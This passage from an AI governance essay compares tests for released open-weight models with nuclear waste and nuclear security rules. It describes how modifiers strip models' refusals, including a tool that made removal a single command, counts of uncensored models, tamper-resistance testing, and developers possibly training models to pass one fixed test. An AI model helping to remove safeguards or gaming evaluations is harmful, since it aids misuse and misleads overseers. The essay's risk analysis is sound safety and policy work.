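The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows how far apart the two questions are. They trained their models on 550 billion tokens, so a third of the original training would be about 183 billion. Their simulated attacker used 305 million, which is 600 times less. (The models are in fact too small for the EU's rules. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training one took about 2 × 10^22 operations, and the EU counts a model as general-purpose only above 10^23.)

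A person who removes a model's safeguards will therefore normally stay far below the threshold. The rule measures how much work a modifier has done, but a little work can greatly affect safety. The threshold has advantages for the rule's own purpose, because it spares thousands of small companies that adapt a model for customer service or translation.

The EU also has a code of practice that developers of the most capable models can sign. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, according to a sample framework by METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models. The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. In an earlier version of its sample, METR also called for testing with state-of-the-art methods of drawing out a model's abilities, so that developers don't underestimate them.

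This kind of standard becomes stricter as methods improve, unlike a fixed number of training steps. It is also harder to check, because evaluators may disagree about what the state of the art is. If a developer tests only with the best methods, the result shows what a very skilled modifier could do, but not how many people have that skill.

### Is there anything like a drilling record?

DOE bases its assumed rate of future drilling at WIPP on a century of wells in the Delaware Basin. The nearest equivalent for AI models is the record of models and modified versions that people have published on the website Hugging Face.

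People commonly modify released models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that fine-tuned models account for 21 percent of downloads, and models trained further on large amounts of general text for another 16 percent. About 7 percent of downloads are of models that have been modified at least twice. An assessment that considers only one round of changes leaves these models out.

Most modifications have nothing to do with safety, so some researchers have counted only "uncensored" models, which no longer refuse unsafe requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models. The number of new ones grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025.

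*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a report by the security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers found 3,471 original modifications and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed and republished. Including the copies in a rate of modification would count the same modification more than once. But copies keep a model available after its creator or the website has deleted the original, so an estimate of how many people can get the model has to account for them.

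For 22 months, people published about 89 originals a month. In November 2025 a new tool made the work much easier, and over the next four and a half months the average was about 338 a month. The number of people or groups producing such models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

With these figures, one can calculate a rate in the way that DOE does at WIPP. The answer depends almost entirely on the period chosen:

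| Period used | Originals a month | Implied number in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 89 | About 1,070 |
| Whole record | 131 | About 1,570 |
| After the tool | 338 | About 4,060 |

Using the whole record, as DOE's method does, would give a rate less than 40 percent of the latest one. WIPP's drilling rate lags in the same way, but its record is about 45 times as long. That rate took almost three decades to triple, while the rate here nearly quadrupled as soon as one tool appeared.

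The number of uploads is also a poor measure of harm. The models that Lin and colleagues found averaged more than 15,000 downloads, but fewer than 8 percent had more than 10,000, so a few popular models account for most of the use. Garcia and colleagues looked for software that relies on uncensored models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They classified 25 percent as explicitly malicious because the developers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The purpose of the others was ambiguous.

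### What the record misses

Oil companies have to file paperwork for their wells, which DOE can look up, but nobody has to report a modified model. Garcia and colleagues could not count private repositories, models that people run on their own machines or pass on directly, or uploads to the Chinese websites ModelScope and Gitee. They searched mainly by keyword, so they could also have missed models with innocent names. They used an AI model to sort the results and did not check its accuracy against human judgment.

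Hugging Face's own labels would not fill the gap. Lin and colleagues found that the website had flagged only about 17 percent of the uncensored models they counted.

The public record of modified models probably covers the least dangerous modifiers best. A hobbyist who wants recognition publishes a modified model and advertises it, while someone who has spent a million dollars preparing a biological attack has strong reason to keep their work secret. The record could therefore show no change even as the number of the most dangerous modifiers grew.

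The record also consists mostly of models that no longer refuse, while OpenAI's study was at least as concerned with training that adds dangerous skills. The record is good evidence that someone will quickly remove the refusals from a popular open model, so an assessor can treat that as practically certain, much as the Yucca Mountain rule treats the borehole. But it contains hardly any information about how often people try to teach a model dangerous skills, or how well they succeed.

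A modification rate based on small models may overstate how many people will modify a very large one, at least until the hardware becomes cheaper. About 41 percent of the entries in the 10a Labs data have 3 to 8 billion parameters and can run on a good home computer, but even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, which requires several expensive data-center chips.

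### How quickly does a frozen modifier go out of date?

The Yucca Mountain rule assumes that technology will stay as it is on the day of the license application. A developer who makes the same assumption about the people who modify its model has to ask how long its description of them will stay accurate, and AI is now changing what they can do.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. It used eight research tasks, some of which involve fine-tuning a model. The AI under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one data-center chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and compared the AI results with the best human attempt at each task.

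Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did. This efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

For a modifier, greater efficiency has the same effect as a larger budget. If it doubles every d months, the advantage over a description that is t months old is:

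advantage = 2^(t ÷ d)

Suppose a developer tests a model against an attacker who can use 100,000 chip-hours for experiments. With a doubling time of 3 months, an attacker a year later gets the same results from 100,000 ÷ 16, or 6,250, chip-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn give a range of 1.7 to 5 months for the doubling time. At 5 months, the chip-hours needed fall by a factor of about 5 after a year, and at 1.7 months they fall by a factor of more than 130.

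A different measure from the same study is much less alarming. Judged by final score alone, regardless of how much computing a model used, performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, or improved about 77 percent a year, with no acceleration. An assessor who assumes the modifier has a limited budget should probably look at efficiency, while one who assumes almost unlimited money and asks how dangerous the model could become should look at the final score.

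Modifiers may not benefit in full. The tasks in *TasteVal* give quick and clear feedback, which is harder to get when the goal is a working biological weapon. The three open-weight models in the test were all behind the leading models when they came out. The leading models are closed, so their providers can build in refusals, and both Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model refused one of the eight tasks. Skill at choosing experiments also does not supply specialist data, and O'Brien and colleagues thought the lack of such data might be the main obstacle.

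Removing a model's refusals took a working knowledge of how such models function internally until November 2025, according to Garcia and colleagues. Since then, it has taken a single command. An assessment from early 2025 that assumed only specialists could do this would have been out of date within a year.

OpenAI's study shows how even a careful assessment can become outdated. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues had good reason to leave out self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level of it. Fourteen months later, Jaffe and Sherburn found that an AI model could choose experiments more efficiently than human experts. The weights of gpt-oss have not changed, but someone modifying it can now get help that the expert team in OpenAI's test did not have.

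## Would a stylized modifier be an honest convention or a hidden guess?

A rule that assumed the same imaginary modifier for every released AI model could be an honest convention if people used the result only to describe what that modifier can do. It would become a hidden guess if someone treated a pass as proof that a release is safe, because safety also depends on how many real modifiers there are, what resources they have, and whether they share what they learn.

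Regulators do not seem to have written such a rule, and little has been written comparing released AI models with waste repositories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The review covers the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, but not waste disposal. The example rule below is therefore invented, and most of the comparison is inference from two separate fields.

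### A specimen rule

The specimen copies the form of the Yucca Mountain borehole rule by specifying who acts, with what equipment and how often, and by setting a limit on the result.

| Part of the rule | Yucca Mountain borehole | Specimen for a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A crew looking for water | A small team that wants the model's help with a biological weapon |
| Skill | That of today's water drillers | Enough to run a standard fine-tuning job, plus a degree in biology |
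| Equipment | Drilling methods now common in the region | $1 million of computing, and the best AI tools available on the day of the assessment |
| Material | One degraded waste package | Public data, plus a specialist dataset that costs up to $200,000 |
| Number of events | One borehole | One attempt, lasting three months |
| What the rule leaves out | Further holes, and unlikely natural events | Other modifiers, and anything they have published |
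| Limit | Yearly dose to the reference person | The altered model's score on a fixed set of laboratory questions |

The developer would hire people to play the modifier, let them make the attempt, and report the score. The figures are round numbers. The computing budget is based on OpenAI's study, and the price of the dataset is based on O'Brien and colleagues. The three months come from the safety policy of Magic, an AI company, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, quotes this as one of the more detailed descriptions in the industry.

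Applying the six questions to the specimen shows that much depends on who writes it.

| Question | A regulator fixes the rule | The developer picks the same assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Declared as a convention? | Yes | Only if the developer chooses to |
| Set by someone else, in public? | Yes | No |
| Result stated conditionally? | Yes, if the rule prescribes the wording | Only if the developer chooses to |
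| Direction of error known? | For most single assumptions, but not for the whole | The same |
| Effect of other choices shown? | Not as written, but easy to add | Only if the developer chooses to |
| Anything that triggers revision? | Not as written, and too late for released models | No |

The fourth question is the hardest to settle. Using hired experts may overstate the danger, because they may be better at modifying models than most people who do it. Allowing only one attempt, without outside help, understates the danger, and nobody can say which effect is larger.

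The fifth is easy to fix. A team that spends $1 million could also report its score after the first $10,000 and the first $100,000. Readers would then see whether the score had levelled off or was still rising when the money ran out.

A regulator could also review the figures every six months, but a stricter rule would protect people only from models released later, not from weights that are already public.

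### Intruders who mean harm

Repository studies usually leave out deliberate intrusions on the grounds that the intruders are responsible for the consequences, but von Winterfeldt thought the distinction between deliberate and accidental intrusion was easily blurred. For example, people might open a repository to store more waste and accidentally hit a pocket of pressurized radioactive brine. He wanted researchers to study deliberate intrusions with unintended results.

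A rule for released models can't leave out hostile modifiers in the same way, because the people harmed by a biological attack had no part in modifying the model.

Including hostile modifiers also means that evaluators need the worst result from several methods, not the average. DOE can place its borehole at random and average the results because a drilling crew, unlike a hostile modifier, does not look for the weakest point. Suppose nine of ten ways to retrain a model raise its score on a dangerous task to 40, and the tenth raises it to 80. The average is 44, but a modifier who tries all ten ends up with a model that scores 80. *TamperBench* (2026) makes testing several methods practical with a set of tools that runs nine kinds of attack to measure how well models resist tampering, and it applies them to 21 open-weight models.

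The nuclear industry has a separate convention for people who mean harm, called the design basis threat, which is probably a better model for AI than the borehole scenario. It describes the attackers that a nuclear site's own security must be able to defeat. According to the NRC, its regulations have included such descriptions since 1979.

The current version, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is much like the specimen rule. The attackers have military training, are willing to die, and know which equipment to destroy. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have an accomplice on the staff who disables alarms. They may come in several groups through several entrances. The site's operators must also prepare for vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

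It helps that the description doesn't include a probability, because experts on nuclear terrorism disagree even more than the experts on drilling did. Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, cite one scholar who put the chance that a terrorist group will acquire a nuclear weapon at far below one in a million. Another put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on American soil within ten years at 50 percent. The two estimates are for different events, but no regulator could base a licensing decision on either.

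GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the NRC turns this convention into a working test:

1. NRC staff follow intelligence reports on terrorist groups worldwide, and review the threat twice a year.
2. They recommend which abilities and weapons the imaginary attackers should have, and the agency's commissioners decide.
3. Each plant writes a security plan for defeating those attackers.
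4. The NRC stages mock attacks on the plant to see whether the plan works.

The NRC has changed the description after real events. In 1993 terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with a parked vehicle, and an intruder drove into a nuclear plant site, so the agency added a vehicle bomb to the description. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it increased the number of attackers and expanded their weaponry. A stylized modifier could work the same way, with a team of testers in the role of the mock attackers.

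### What can regulators observe?

The Academy's committee could say that science offers no basis for predicting drillers thousands of years from now. An AI developer has weaker grounds for saying this about modifiers, because people start modifying a popular open model soon after its release, and many of them publish the results. A regulator could compare those results with the stylized modifier every few months. Kirkham and Kuperman list this kind of comparison among the uses of a design basis threat, which gives officials a profile to check against later information about real attackers.

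Von Winterfeldt borrowed from criminal law the idea that an intrusion, like a crime, requires motivation, opportunity and capability. With a released model, anyone with an internet connection has the opportunity. Capability is partly visible in the tools and altered models that people publish, and testers can measure more of it, but motivation remains hidden.

So the Academy's argument still applies to how many dangerous people there are and what they want, but it does not justify a developer in assuming that removing a model's refusals still takes rare expertise.

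### Is there a part that anyone can calculate?

The National Academies' approach worked because only half of the problem needed a convention. For the other half, they concluded that the important physical processes were understood well enough "to make calculations possible and meaningful".

AI models probably don't have such a calculable half. Physicists can use plutonium's half-life to calculate how much will be left after 10,000 years, but nobody has a theory for calculating a model's dangerous abilities from its weights and a modifier's budget. Evaluators have to try modifying the model and see what happens. If a modifier with $1 million fails, they can't calculate what one with $10 million would achieve. They can fit a curve to the results at smaller budgets, but results from a new training method may not follow it.

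The National Academies warned that the most worrying errors in a repository assessment come from leaving out an important process, because such an error could invalidate the whole assessment and be impossible to detect. That warning applies even more to AI models, where researchers understand much less about the processes involved.

Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing with full access to its own model, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

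Safety engineers would not expect testing alone to settle the matter. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize safety cases for advanced AI that rely on a developer finding no problems just before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of careful decisions throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of the case for its safety.

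Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, comes closer to that standard because it gives a reason for the model's ignorance. But it does not show how much of the lost knowledge a modifier with better documents could restore. Giving auditors full access to a model also helps. Britain's AI Security Institute points out that tests limited to a model's inputs and outputs cannot assess the risks of modifying it, and recommends worst-case tests that include hostile fine-tuning. Such tests give better measurements but do not replace a theory.

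### Why can one attempt mislead?

A single borehole can represent many, because a critic who expects ten can multiply the dose by ten. That scaling doesn't work for attempts to modify a model, because each attempt usually either reaches the dangerous level or doesn't, and one success may be enough to cause a disaster.

Suppose that each of N modifiers works independently and succeeds with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is:

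P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this gives 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. The specimen rule tests only one attempt, which would fail 999 times out of 1,000. The developer would therefore almost certainly report a pass, even though someone would more likely than not turn the model into a weapon.

| Number of modifiers | Chance of at least one success (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|
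| 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | 95 percent |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99 percent |

Both p and N are made up here. 10a Labs counted more than 1,055 publishers of uncensored models, but the number of people who would try to build a weapon is surely far smaller.

Repeating the test is of limited help. If n independent attempts all fail, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence only that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The next table shows what this bound still allows for a population of 1,000 modifiers.

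| Failed test attempts | Highest p not ruled out | Chance of at least one success among 1,000 modifiers at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | Nearly 100 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent | Nearly 100 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 63 percent |
| 300,000 | 0.001 percent | 1 percent |

At $1 million each, 3,000 attempts would cost $3 billion. These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because they treat every failure alike. If the limit is a score of 50, a team reaching only 15 is much better evidence of safety than a team reaching 49. Reporting the score, not just pass or fail, therefore matters a great deal.

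The same problem arises within a single attempt. Evaluators often let a model try each task several times and count it as solved if any try succeeds. A model that solves a task in 2 percent of its tries has about a 10 percent chance of solving it within five tries and an 87 percent chance within 100. Zhang finds that developers' published descriptions of attackers are too vague to determine which number better reflects an attacker's time and money. A specimen rule would also have to specify the number of tries.

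### What if attempts are not independent?

Real modifiers start from the same weights, and many use the same tools and data, which can make the 63 percent too high. Suppose p = 0.001 reflects doubt about whether the model can reach the dangerous level at all, so that either every competent modifier succeeds or none does. The chance of at least one success is then 0.1 percent, however many people try.

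Between these extremes, suppose 1,000 modifiers fall into 50 groups of 20, and everyone in a group uses the same method. That amounts to 50 independent attempts, so the chance of at least one success is about 5 percent. The average number of successes is one in each of the three cases (1,000 × 0.001), but when attempts are linked, it is less likely that anyone succeeds, and more modifiers succeed when one does.

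But modifiers also learn from one another, which raises the risk. Take 1,000 modifiers who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If they work in isolation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. Now suppose they work in five rounds of 200, and the results they publish after each round double everyone's chances in the next. The chance of at least one success rises to about 46 percent, although each modifier in the last round still has only a 1 in 625 chance.

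The ability to share a successful modification matters even more. A borehole affects the people who use one aquifer, but someone who alters a model can upload the result, and anyone who downloads it can use the dangerous model without repeating the work. The harm then depends less on how many people could have made the modification than on how many want to use it. An assessor who assumes a typical modifier will miss this, because everyone else can use the version made by the most able one.

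For this reason, the worst assumption in the specimen is probably that the modifier gets no help. A better rule would let the testers start from whatever altered versions and tools people have already published for similar models. It could also follow the borehole rule more closely. Just as DOE must assume that the drill hits a package, the developer would have to assume that the model's refusals are gone and calculate what follows.

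### The case for fixing a modifier by rule

The most practical argument for a stylized modifier is that it would make results comparable. O'Brien and colleagues found it difficult to compare their attacks with those in earlier studies because the models, data and training settings all differed. One study had described its attacks as extensive without giving the number of examples or training steps. *TamperBench* reports the same problems across the field.

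According to a study that Zhang cites, the correlations between six agencies' ratings of companies on environmental and social issues range from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. More than a third of the divergence arose because the agencies chose to rate different things. Two developers who imagine different attackers could disagree about the same model for a similar reason.

In nuclear security too, Kirkham and Kuperman found that the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense use the same national intelligence estimates but assume different attackers. The NRC requires power reactors, but not research reactors, to defend against its design basis threat, even though some research reactors hold uranium that terrorists could use in a bomb. They argue that every site where an attack could be catastrophic should defend against the same threat, because the government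 lacks the information to justify different ones. The same reasoning supports a single modifier for all models that could help with mass killing.

Comparing models also depends less on getting the modifier exactly right. The National Academies noted that an assessment can show some ways of handling waste are clearly worse than others even when the uncertainties are large. If the same team with the same budget gets far more out of one model than another, that is useful evidence about how the two compare, even if no real attacker resembles the team. It is not conclusive, because a different team might rank them differently.

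A second advantage is that the rule produces a clear conditional claim that another team can check, such as "A team with $1 million, $200,000 worth of data and three months could not raise this model's score above 50." A developer's assurance that its model poses no significant added risk is much harder to test.

Finally, a fixed modifier makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a worrying score by deciding afterwards that no real attacker would have had such a large budget. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify the attacker before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The proposed description covers technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time.

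Current practice leaves developers a lot of room to choose convenient assumptions. Zhang surveyed twelve developers' safety policies published by April 2026. Cohere, Nvidia and the South Korean company NAVER described no attacker for biological or cyber misuse, and others used terms such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing about the attackers they had in mind, although they cannot withdraw a model after release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan calls for credible, transparent and widely accepted standards, and considers each new release without them "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

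### The case against it

The main objection is that people would read a pass as "safe". They could easily repeat the number 50 and the word "pass" without mentioning the budget, the three months or the single attempt. Something similar happened when the Energy Secretary recommended Yucca Mountain based on a stylized calculation.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what a company has already decided. They object to a proposal to turn arguments about AI safety into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting. Experience in other industries gives this objection some support. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American security regimes, including the one for nuclear sites. It found that detailed rules make requirements clearer and more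 consistent, but can lead companies to tick boxes instead of thinking about security. Under flexible rules, companies may spend too little unless someone reviews their plans.

Developers could also train their models to pass the test. In one of the mock attacks that GAO observed, information about the scenario had leaked, which may have helped the guards. An AI developer that knows the specimen's dataset and questions could make its model resist that particular training but leave it open to other modifications. The NRC limits this problem at nuclear plants by keeping the details of its design basis threat secret. Secrecy would make the AI test harder to game, but it would also stop outsiders from checking whether the assumptions are reasonable.

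Having a regulator choose the attacker does not fully prevent convenient assumptions either. When the NRC revised its design basis threat in 2003, its staff dropped some of the weapons they had first proposed, which the industry had called too expensive to defend against. The NRC said further analysis of the intelligence had changed its view. The commissioners removed two more weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use. They did not consider it reasonable to expect private guards to defend against these weapons, but gave no criteria for what is reasonable. GAO reported that the NRC later moved the job of collecting industry comments away from the staff who assess threats.

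The deepest problem is that any budget depends on a belief about attackers. In the 1990s the NRC's design basis threat was a team of three, helped by one insider who only supplied information. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International traces this to a view from the 1970s that the authorities would detect any larger conspiracy. On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers attacked in four teams. The number three depended on a mistaken belief about the police and intelligence services, even though it had looked like a technical specification.

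The specimen's $1 million works the same way. In RAND's categories of attackers who might steal model weights, a lone professional has up to $10,000 and a few weeks, while the highest category covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A $1 million limit leaves out the richest of these attackers. The reason might be that they could build a dangerous model without the release, which is an argument others can examine, or it might be a guess that they would not bother.

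A regulator can at least state such an exclusion openly. NRC rules have said since 1967 that plants need not defend against an "enemy of the United States". The agency was thinking of a Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida, which would have been the armed forces' responsibility. Kirkham and Kuperman stress that a design basis threat is usually weaker than the worst credible attack, and that the government is supposed to handle anything beyond it. An AI rule could exclude states and very rich groups just as openly, but it is much less clear who would stop them once they had the weights.
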